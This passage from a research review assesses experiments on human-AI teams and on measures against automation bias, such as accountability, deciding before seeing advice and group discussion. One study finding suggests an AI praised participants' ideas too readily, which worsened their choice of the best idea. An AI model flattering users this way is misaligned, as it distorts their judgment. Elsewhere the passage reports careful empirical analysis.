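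The 2019 plan also included a direct test of routines. Some players would keep the same partner for the first six rounds, long enough to form habits, while others would change partners every round and have to rely on talking. Perkowski and colleagues expected an AI to do more harm where habits had formed. The abstract of the published article reports differences by skill but not between these two groups. Columbia's account suggests that the routines of highly skilled teams helped them adjust to the AI, so strong routines may not be the weakness that the researchers expected.

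### One person with AI and two people without it

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble in which teams worked with or without an AI from the start. The 2025 version covers 776 professionals, and the version published in June 2026 covers 791. Between May and July 2024, these professionals each spent a day on real problems from their own business units, such as oral care or grooming. Some worked alone, and others worked by video call in pairs of one commercial specialist and one research and development specialist. About half of each group had an AI based on OpenAI's GPT-4 and an hour's training in using it.

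Each person or pair came up with five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Experts who did not know how each proposal was produced rated them from 1 to 10. The table gives proposal quality and the change in positive emotions over the task, both in standard deviations relative to people who worked alone without AI.

| Who did the work | Proposals | Quality | Share in the top 10% | Positive emotions |
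|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 5.8% | 0 |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% | +0.27 |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% | +0.46 |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% | +0.64 |

On average, one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. An employer who cares only about average quality could therefore get the same result with half the staff. Employees who rarely develop products also improved, by 0.32 standard deviations, when they worked alone with the AI, but pairs of these employees did no better than one of them working alone.

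AI's benefit to pairs is much less clear. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 higher than pairs without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.24). The reported *p* implies a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0.39, so the true benefit to a pair could be zero or as large as the benefit to an individual. *The Cybernetic Teammate* nevertheless divides 0.15 by the individual gain of 0.37 and suggests that about 40% of that gain came from help that pairs can use too. On this view, the other 60% came from the AI doing what a colleague would have done. The researchers call the split indicative, and the interval is too wide to support a much stronger claim.

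Pairs with AI were the most likely to write a proposal in the top tenth, and about 19 of their 126 proposals ranked there. Their advantage over individuals with AI was borderline significant (*p* = 0.06), and the evidence for an advantage over pairs without AI was weaker (*p* = 0.19). This is limited support for the Dropbox interviewer's interpretation that the highest quality still requires human teamwork.

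The AI may have made people worse at judging their own ideas. Pairs without AI chose the best of their five ideas about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that the AI praised ideas too readily, or that people think less deeply about ideas they did not work out themselves. The ideas that people with AI chose were still better, because all five of their ideas tended to be better.

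In many participants' proposals, more than three-quarters of the sentences came from the AI almost unchanged. These participants may have stopped paying attention, or they may have worked hard on their instructions and been satisfied with the answer. Others used none of the AI's sentences. The experiment had no condition in which the AI wrote a proposal alone, so it cannot show how much the people added.

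People with AI reported more enthusiasm and energy than people without it, and individuals with AI also reported less anxiety and frustration. But participants had signed up for a company programme to learn about generative AI, and those in the other conditions spent the day without it. The researchers first measured mood after assigning people to conditions, which controls for any initial disappointment but not for the pleasure of trying a new tool for a day. The mood questions did not cover whether people trusted their colleague.

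People with AI produced better work than people without it, but were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth. They did not know that other participants had no AI, so some may have assumed that everyone had the same help.

### More advertisements per person, fewer per team

The October 2026 version of Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* reports the largest of the four experiments, which ran in October 2024. Its 2,234 participants produced 11,024 advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They had 40 minutes and worked with either another person or an AI agent. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could make pictures with DALL-E 3, and could do everything a human partner could except submit the advertisement. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had, but 94.5% of those with an AI recognised it.

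The main result is that people with an AI submitted 50% more advertisements per worker. Human pairs submitted an average of 7.6, and a person with an AI submitted 5.8:

$$\text{per worker: } \frac{5.8}{7.6/2} \approx 1.5 \qquad\qquad \text{per team: } \frac{5.8}{7.6} \approx 0.76$$

A team of one person and an AI produced about a quarter less than a team of two people, with half the human labour. Whether that is a success depends on whether the second person had other work to do.

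The comparison also can't show that the AI increased the number of advertisements, because nobody in the experiment worked alone. If a person alone would have submitted 5.8 advertisements, the AI added none, and the difference per worker came entirely from time that human pairs lost to coordinating. They certainly lost some, because both people in a pair had to confirm each submission. Ju and Aral acknowledge that they had no solo workers for comparison, and cite other studies in which AI made individuals more productive. Those studies make an effect of zero unlikely, but the size of the effect in this experiment remains unknown.

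On a seven-point scale, raters scored the text of advertisements from human-AI teams 0.32 points higher but the images 0.14 points lower. They were equally likely to say they would click on ads from either kind of team. The texts from human-AI teams were also more similar to each other, which could be a drawback for a client who wants a choice of campaigns.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared nearly five million times and drew 7,546 clicks. Ads from the two kinds of team did equally well on click rates, cost per click and the time people spent reading the report. The difference in click rates could plausibly be anywhere from 6% in favour of human pairs to 4% in favour of human-AI teams.

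Ju and Aral are more positive in the abstract, where they write that better text raised click rates and reading time. They base this on a statistical model that splits the total effect into parts. In that model, the better text from human-AI teams raised their click rate by about 1%, and 1% of 7,546 clicks is about 75. Ju and Aral did not randomly assign text quality, so advertisements with better text may have differed in other ways too.

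Working with an AI changed how people communicated more than it changed their results. People sent 56% more messages to an AI partner than to a human one, and a larger share of those messages were about the task. Human pairs devoted more of their messages to rapport and emotion. People also left more of the writing to AI partners, which produced 58% of the text on average, compared with an average of 50% by definition for each partner in a human pair.

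*Collaborating with AI Agents* claims that task-focused messages made human-AI teams more productive, but its estimates don't support this. In human pairs, sending only task-focused messages, rather than none, was associated with about 4.2 fewer advertisements. The estimate for human-AI teams is 4.7 higher, which leaves a gain of half an advertisement, with a margin of error of nearly two. The evidence linking task-focused messages to quality is stronger. People who delegated more to the AI had better text in their advertisements but submitted fewer of them, and Ju and Aral suggest that heavy delegators may have been less engaged.

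### A spacecraft crew with a hidden human

The "AI pilot" in the fourth experiment, from *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), was a human experimenter with an electronically altered voice, whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI called Alice. Crews of three steered a virtual spacecraft through rings, with one member controlling left and right, another up and down, and the third the speed. Alice always controlled the speed.

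Crews with the AI, Alice, got through clearly fewer rings than all-human crews, although Alice was an expert and the others were beginners. Both kinds of crew did about equally well on the large rings, but crews with Alice did worse on the smaller ones, which required closer coordination. People flying with Alice also pressed their controls more often. The researchers think these people were trying to compensate for what they saw as the AI's shortcomings, and that this disrupted coordination and contributed to the poorer results.

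Although a human did Alice's job, the study's design is too weak to show that merely believing a teammate is an AI makes a crew worse. The researchers tested the all-human crews first and the crews with Alice later, instead of assigning people at random. Alice used a keyboard and an ordinary screen, while everyone else wore a headset. The expert playing Alice may also have flown too fast for beginners to follow. The final comparison left out 13 of the 23 all-human crews, because of technical faults or missed sessions, but only one of the 13 crews with Alice. If poorly organised crews were more likely to miss a session, these exclusions removed more weak crews from the all-human side.

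### Why the results point in different directions

| Experiment | Task | Humans in the team | AI | Replaced or joined | Time observed | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Video game | Two, then one | The game's built-in player | Replaced a teammate midway | Six one-minute rounds before and six after | 8% worse at first, no difference by the last round |
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | Product proposals | One or two | GPT-4, and GPT-4o in July | Joined | One-day workshop | Individuals better; pairs not clearly better |
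| *Collaborating with AI Agents* | Advertisements | Two, or one with AI | GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 | Took the place of a partner from the start | 40 minutes | 50% more per worker, about a quarter less per team; equal in the field |
| *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* | Virtual spacecraft | Three, or two with "AI" | None: a hidden expert | Took the place of a crew member from the start | Three sessions on separate days | Worse, especially on harder rings |

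An AI added to a team raises output if it contributes more than the team loses by working with it. An AI that replaces a team member must also make up for that person's contribution. The same AI could therefore raise output when it joins a team but lower it when it replaces someone.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the Procter & Gamble experiment allows both comparisons. Replacing a colleague with an AI means going from two people without AI (+0.24) to one person with it (+0.37), and quality was no lower. But nobody in that experiment had to lose a partner and adjust to a replacement within minutes, as the video game players did.

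The results also depend on what the researchers counted. At Procter & Gamble, each team submitted one proposal, so a second person could improve it but not add another. In the advertising experiment, people submitted as many advertisements as they could, so having one fewer person affected the total. If Ju and Aral had asked each team for a single advertisement, they might have reported no difference.

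The tasks also required different kinds of coordination. A product developer can take time to consider the AI's suggestion and discard it, and the AI's next message will take account of the reply. In the game and the spacecraft, people had to predict a partner's next move within a second or so. This may be why weaker players lost the most from an AI in the game, whereas inexperienced product developers gained from one. The AI gave the developers knowledge they lacked, but the players couldn't follow their faster partner. Kogut's advice to start with the most skilled workers may therefore suit a warehouse or a cockpit better than an office.

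An AI's knowledge matters as well as its skill. In the pilot-selection experiment, teams chose better only when the AI had all the facts.

### What newer AI might change

The image results are the most likely to be out of date. Ju and Aral attribute the weaker pictures to GPT-4o's poor judgment of what people find attractive, which they expect to improve. Current models are far more capable with both text and pictures. If human-AI teams matched human pairs on pictures and still produced better text, they might now outperform them in the field. The loss of variety is less likely to disappear, because people who use the same strong model may still get similar texts from it.

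At Procter & Gamble, a stronger model would probably widen the gap between people with AI and people without it. It might not make adding a second person more valuable, since the average benefit among AI users was already close to zero (0.39 for pairs against 0.37 for individuals). The missing comparison with AI working alone would also become more urgent. Human-AI combinations have on average done worse than the better of the two alone, and if a current model can write an excellent proposal by itself, a company needs to know whether its staff improve it.

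Unlike current agents, the game's AI could not hold a conversation, so a player could not ask it to keep left. An agent that understood such a request might restore a team's routines sooner. Skill alone would not be enough, because the AI in the experiment already beat 97% of the players.

People have changed since these studies, as well as models. The researchers planned the video game experiment three years before ChatGPT appeared, and the Procter & Gamble staff of 2024 used such tools only moderately. Greater familiarity with AI might reduce the suspicion that players reported. Familiarity is the only thing that could have changed for the spacecraft crews, because their experiment had no actual AI to improve.

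### Whether a dysfunction caused the change in output

Researchers can show that an AI lowered both trust and output by giving it to randomly chosen teams, but this alone doesn't show that the loss of trust lowered output. To test that, they would have to change trust separately, for example by letting some teams practise with the AI until they trusted it, and then see whether output improved.

None of the four experiments did this. In the video game, trust and effort fell along with output, but the researchers surveyed players only after the sixth and twelfth rounds, so they could not follow the three together. At Procter & Gamble, judgement of ideas got worse while the finished work got better. Ju and Aral suggest that recognising the AI changes how people communicate and delegate, which then changes quality, but they describe this account as correlational. People at ease with AI might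 both recognise it sooner and use it better.

The spacecraft experiment comes closest to testing whether these breakdowns reduce a team's output, though it tests the effect of silence, not distrust. Trust in Alice rose with each session, yet crews with Alice still did worse than all-human crews, and the difference was clearer in the second and third sessions than in the first. The researchers also varied whether crews could speak freely, use only command words such as "faster", or not speak at all. Crews with Alice talked less when they were free to, which the researchers suggest may have contributed to their poorer results. But the gap was just as clear when nobody could speak, so a lack of talk cannot be the main reason. Talking made little difference to the all-human crews either, so this task is poorly suited to measuring how silence affects output.

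## Measures that restore checking, dissent and responsibility

People may check an AI's work less carefully because the AI shares the task with them. An employer can respond by holding them accountable for the result, changing when they see the AI's advice, or having colleagues question that advice together. Researchers have tested all three measures, but mostly with one person working with an AI, so the results are better evidence about over-reliance than about silence or distrust among colleagues.

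### Answering for accuracy

The idea of using accountability against automation bias comes from research on cockpits. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges could not. Those with the aid still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it, and followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better, with 89 correct responses against 84.

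Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability would reduce automation bias. They wanted to counter the tendency of people who share a task with a machine to feel less responsible for it and so put less thought into it. In a flight simulation, they made some participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* (2023) reports in its literature review that these participants verified the system's recommendations more and showed less automation bias.

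The same approach did less for real pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and the accountability they imposed made no significant difference to performance. This may be because pilots are already accountable for their passengers in their normal work. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable.

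A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, used a simulated combat task with 52 students. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but accountability eliminated the difference. The evidence is modest because, if the students were divided evenly, each of the four combinations of reliability and accountability had only 13 people.

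### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

*Check the box!* compared accountability with a simpler measure, warning people that the AI makes mistakes. Its 93 participants, mostly psychology students, each worked alone with a dashboard that rated ten applicants for a job. They had up to ten minutes to choose five, and then did the same for a second job. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, and participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

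One group got basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. A third read that they were legally required to verify the dashboard's assessment, were responsible for the decision, and would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| Average | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
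|---|---|---|---|
| Said they checked because they felt responsible (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Detailed profile pages visited, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on chat transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (out of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (out of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

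The warning increased checking on some measures, while the reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on any of them. Neither led to better choices, but people who had read the warning rated their own decisions significantly higher than the group with basic instructions did.

Part of the reason may be that they checked in the wrong place. For the second job, checking increased significantly only in the transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which did not contain the dashboard's errors. A general warning gives people a reason to check without indicating where the errors are. The task was also easy. Every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants, which left little room for improvement.

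More specific instruction may work better. *Check the box!* cites another flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, in which people who learned about automation bias and how to counter it did better than people who were only prompted to verify. In studies of process control, people who had encountered the system's errors during training relied on it less afterwards. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* is more favourable to warnings and concludes that they make people less likely to adopt an AI's bias.

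*Check the box!* suggests going further by planting errors in the system and pointing out any that people miss. This is especially appealing when the AI makes few errors of its own. In the circuit-board experiment, planted defects would have given the inspectors who worked after the robot something to find. But each planted case takes up working time, and someone has to make sure none affects a real decision.

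### The process or the outcome

*Check the box!* suggests that the reminder may have failed because it made people think mainly of the outcome. Earlier research had found that judgement improves when people are accountable for the process, meaning they have to justify how they reached a decision, but not when they are accountable for the outcome, meaning they only have to be right.

The explanation doesn't fit very well, because the participants expected questions about their reasoning, which is accountability for the process, while accountability for accuracy is what helped in the flight simulation. *Check the box!* also offers a simpler possible explanation, that anyone in an experiment already expects the researchers to judge them, so another reminder changes little.

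The best evidence on the distinction comes from a ten-month forecasting tournament in which people had no AI. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to be judged only on accuracy, only on how well they explained and researched their forecasts, or equally on both. The forecasters all had the same training in good forecasting habits, and they gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean missile test.

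The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 75% chance scores 0.125 if it happens:

$$(1-0.75)^2 + (0-0.25)^2 = 0.125$$

The pooled forecasts of people accountable for outcomes averaged 0.28, compared with 0.33 for people accountable for the process and 0.30 for those accountable for both. A separate group with no accountability scored 0.41, but it also received no feedback, which could explain much of the gap.

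This reverses the usual laboratory finding, and Chang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Most earlier experiments lasted a single session, so participants were under pressure to be right but had no guidance and no time to learn. The forecasters found out repeatedly over ten months whether they had been right, and those accountable only for accuracy could drop whatever wasn't working. People accountable for their process can protect themselves by following standard practice and pointing to it if things go wrong.

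If that is right, whether someone working with an AI should be accountable for outcomes or for process depends on the feedback they get. A demand forecaster who sees last month's sales can answer for outcomes. Process accountability is more practical for a recruiter, who seldom gets such feedback and so cannot learn much from outcome pressure. But process accountability has to reward thought and not just activity. Chang and colleagues based half of their process score on counts such as the number of forecasts and links. The circuit-board inspectors would have scored highly on a measure like that, because they searched thoroughly, but they still missed defects.

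Process accountability did have one clear advantage in the tournament. Forecasters who had to explain themselves shared knowledge more effectively, and people who read their explanations became more accurate. This matters for anyone who inherits a colleague's AI-written analysis and has to decide how much to rely on it.

### When accountability makes people defensive

People who expect to justify a decision may try to make a better one, or one that is easier to defend. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know their audience's views. If they learn of it after deciding, they can only defend their choice, and if they know what the boss thinks, they can simply agree.

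An AI makes the second problem worse because people can use its advice to deflect blame. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, suggest that managers who report to others may expect those people to value an algorithm's advice. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* raises a similar worry that clinicians may defer to a risk score because departing from it would be harder to justify if the patient came to harm. The paper acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from psychiatry. Still, the incentive is easy to see, because a mistake seems less like the doctor's own when the doctor followed the AI's advice.

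Accountability can also strengthen people's existing habits. In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment that did not involve AI, managers from account services and creative departments made predictions with the help of research data. Account services managers who were held accountable gave the research more weight than colleagues who were not, while accountable creative managers gave it less. Accountability made people more confident whether or not their predictions were accurate.

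Expecting an interview afterwards may change how people work with an automated partner, even without a supervisor in the room. Wilkins had 40 people play a simulation with an automated partner. He told half of them to expect an interview afterwards and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how many resources they shared and in both players' scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their actions. Because the second group believed the session didn't count, the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the interview.

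Few recent studies have tested accountability. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* used financial stakes instead of a demand for reasons, and found that they improved accuracy because people overrode the AI more often. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that incentives are the root problem, since even a perfectly rational person will over-rely on an AI if the usual arrangement does not reward the effort of thinking. This is consistent with Dell'Acqua's recruiter, who saves effort to the employer's detriment. The "Teammate Trap" study also varied accountability, and a registered trial by Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, is running until December 2027.

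### Deciding before seeing the advice

Accountability affects people's motives. Changing the order of work addresses a later step, where the AI's answer replaces a judgement the person has not yet formed. If people have to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, they can compare the two.

Early experiments on having people decide before seeing the AI's advice were encouraging. Green and Chen (2019) found that people who decided first performed better with an algorithm's help. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this approach alongside two other ways of forcing people to think, making them request the advice or making them wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did, though participants liked them less. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that people who decided first agreed with the AI less often.

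Less agreement is not always an improvement. Let *r* again be the chance of a right final answer when the AI is right, and *s* the chance when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 85% of the time, a measure that makes people more sceptical pays off only if

$$0.15 \times (\text{rise in } s) > 0.85 \times (\text{fall in } r)$$

If an intervention makes people reject one percentage point more of the AI's good advice, it must also make them correct almost six points more of the bad advice to offset the loss. Many interventions fail to do this because they change how often people follow the AI without helping them tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found this pattern with richer displays of the AI's advice. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI was right in about two-thirds of those cases.

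Later tests have not confirmed the early promise of deciding first. In the 2026 workflow experiment on student dropouts, deciding first led people to follow wrong advice more often. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same task, offers a clue to what goes wrong after the first answer. All 283 participants decided first. As an attention test, some explanations contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of the participants who were shown it missed it.

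The problem is smaller than that figure suggests. The hidden instruction came with the easiest case. Everyone had already judged that case correctly and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on. People who took less than two seconds over their final answers were also no less accurate than people who took more than 20. But the result does show a limit of deciding first. When the AI agreed with them, people spent only about half as long on the second look and almost never changed their minds. If the person and the AI have made the same mistake, deciding first won't help the person catch it, and the AI's agreement seems to confirm the wrong answer.

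The second look takes 13 seconds per case on average and less than six for the typical case. Forming a first answer takes longer for a patient's scan than for a row of grades, so a hospital that bought the AI to save time may lose much of that saving.

A pause requires less thought but more waiting, and people soon resent it if it happens in every case. One solution is to pause only when someone seems too trusting. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested this with science questions and medical diagnoses, and found that pauses at moments of high trust reduced over-reliance. Another is to withhold the advice altogether, which is the better choice under the correlation-neglect model when the AI is weak and repetitive.

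### An AI that argues the other side

A devil's advocate argues against the favoured option whether or not they believe the argument. The role is meant to raise doubts that would otherwise go unspoken, and an AI can play it without risking its standing. Group experiments have had mixed results so far. Contrarian AI teammates made people feel less safe in their team, while an AI that added counterarguments supporting a dissenting junior did not.

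*Adjust for Trust* tested something close to a devil's advocate for individual users. When a user's trust was high, the AI added an explanation of why its recommendation might be wrong. Over-reliance fell by 10% to 23%, and the accuracy of final decisions made when trust was high rose by 8% to 20%. When the AI gave counterarguments every time, the benefit shrank, and in one setting people did worse than with none, perhaps because they had stopped reading them closely.

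If a team makes the AI a permanent critic, colleagues can ignore its objections because they know it objects to everything. Having it object only when people are overconfident seems more promising, but the AI would have to detect overconfidence. People's stated trust is a poor guide to their behavior, and confidence may vary within a group, where one member's overconfidence may keep another quiet.

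### Groups that question the AI together

Adding a second person is not enough to prevent automation bias. *Check the box!* reports that in a flight simulation study of training, two-person crews were as prone to it as people flying alone. How colleagues use the advice may matter more than how many of them see it.

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues compared three ways of working on 19 logic puzzles. Twenty-two students worked alone with an AI, and others worked in teams of four. The AI was a mock-up with prepared answers, 13 right and six wrong. All six errors came after nine right answers in a row, which were meant to build trust. Everyone first spent a minute alone on each puzzle, so even people in the "AI-first" teams had their own answers before they saw the AI's.

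| Arrangement | The remaining two minutes | Final accuracy | Working time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Sees the AI's answer and decides | 69% | 3 minutes |
| Team, AI first | Sees the AI's answer and discusses it | 79% | 12 minutes |
| Team, discussion first | Discusses for a minute, then sees the AI's answer | 75% | 12 minutes |

The teams did better than individuals, but neither those that saw the AI's advice first nor those that talked first significantly outperformed the AI alone, which scored 68%. The two kinds of team differed by four points, less than one puzzle per team. Natali and colleagues report six teams, but their error counts fit seven, three that saw the advice first and four that talked first. The teams that saw the advice first also had two minutes with it, while the others had one, so the experiment can't show which order is better.

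Discussion among peers seems to have helped less than the AI's advice, although the paper's abstract calls it the most powerful booster of performance. The evidence comes from the teams that talked before seeing the AI's answer, the only ones in which one can separate the effect of discussion from that of advice. Before any discussion, their combined individual answers contained 38 errors in 76 puzzles. A minute of discussion reduced the errors to 32, and the AI's answer and another minute of talk reduced them to 19. These teams followed wrong advice less often than those that saw the AI's answer first, but they also rejected more right advice, which is the same trade-off as before.

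Groups also use more working time than individuals. Each puzzle took three minutes in every arrangement, so a team of four used 12 minutes of working time to gain six to ten points. In that time, four people could have solved four puzzles separately. They could also have answered the same puzzle separately with the AI and taken a vote. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain came from talking.

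*It's Hard to Use AI as a Team* (Rosani, Farri and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-month experiment with 60 managers from 12 companies. Teams of three or four used ChatGPT to work on a strategic problem, and each team met five times for a total of 30 hours. In the first meeting, most teams went quiet within an hour and watched the screen while the AI wrote. One person typed short messages such as "OK, go ahead", and the AI answered as if that person were alone. The managers had begun to disengage from the result, as the experiments on loafing would predict, even though they were in the same room.

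Rosani and colleagues then had each team read its own transcript against a checklist, which covered whether members had introduced themselves to the AI, given it more than one role, and explained their reasoning. In later meetings, the teams discussed a prompt before anyone sent it, stopped to judge the output together, and sometimes asked the AI to play a sceptic or a competitor. Working on prompts together took the longest to learn. It is also the most interesting practice, because a colleague who has argued over what to ask has a stake in the answer and a natural opportunity to object.

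Average engagement rose by 30%, and two-thirds of the participants said that their discussions and collaboration had improved. Three in five said that judging the output together reduced problems such as too much trust. But every team got the coaching, so the results don't show how much would have improved without it as managers got used to the tool and to each other. Low scores in the first session also make any later session look good by comparison. The article reports the managers' opinions of their work but no independent rating.

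For ordinary meetings, Rosani and colleagues suggest spending five minutes briefing the AI and 15 minutes having it challenge the team. With four people in the room, that uses 80 minutes of combined working time per meeting, not counting any time spent reviewing the transcript.
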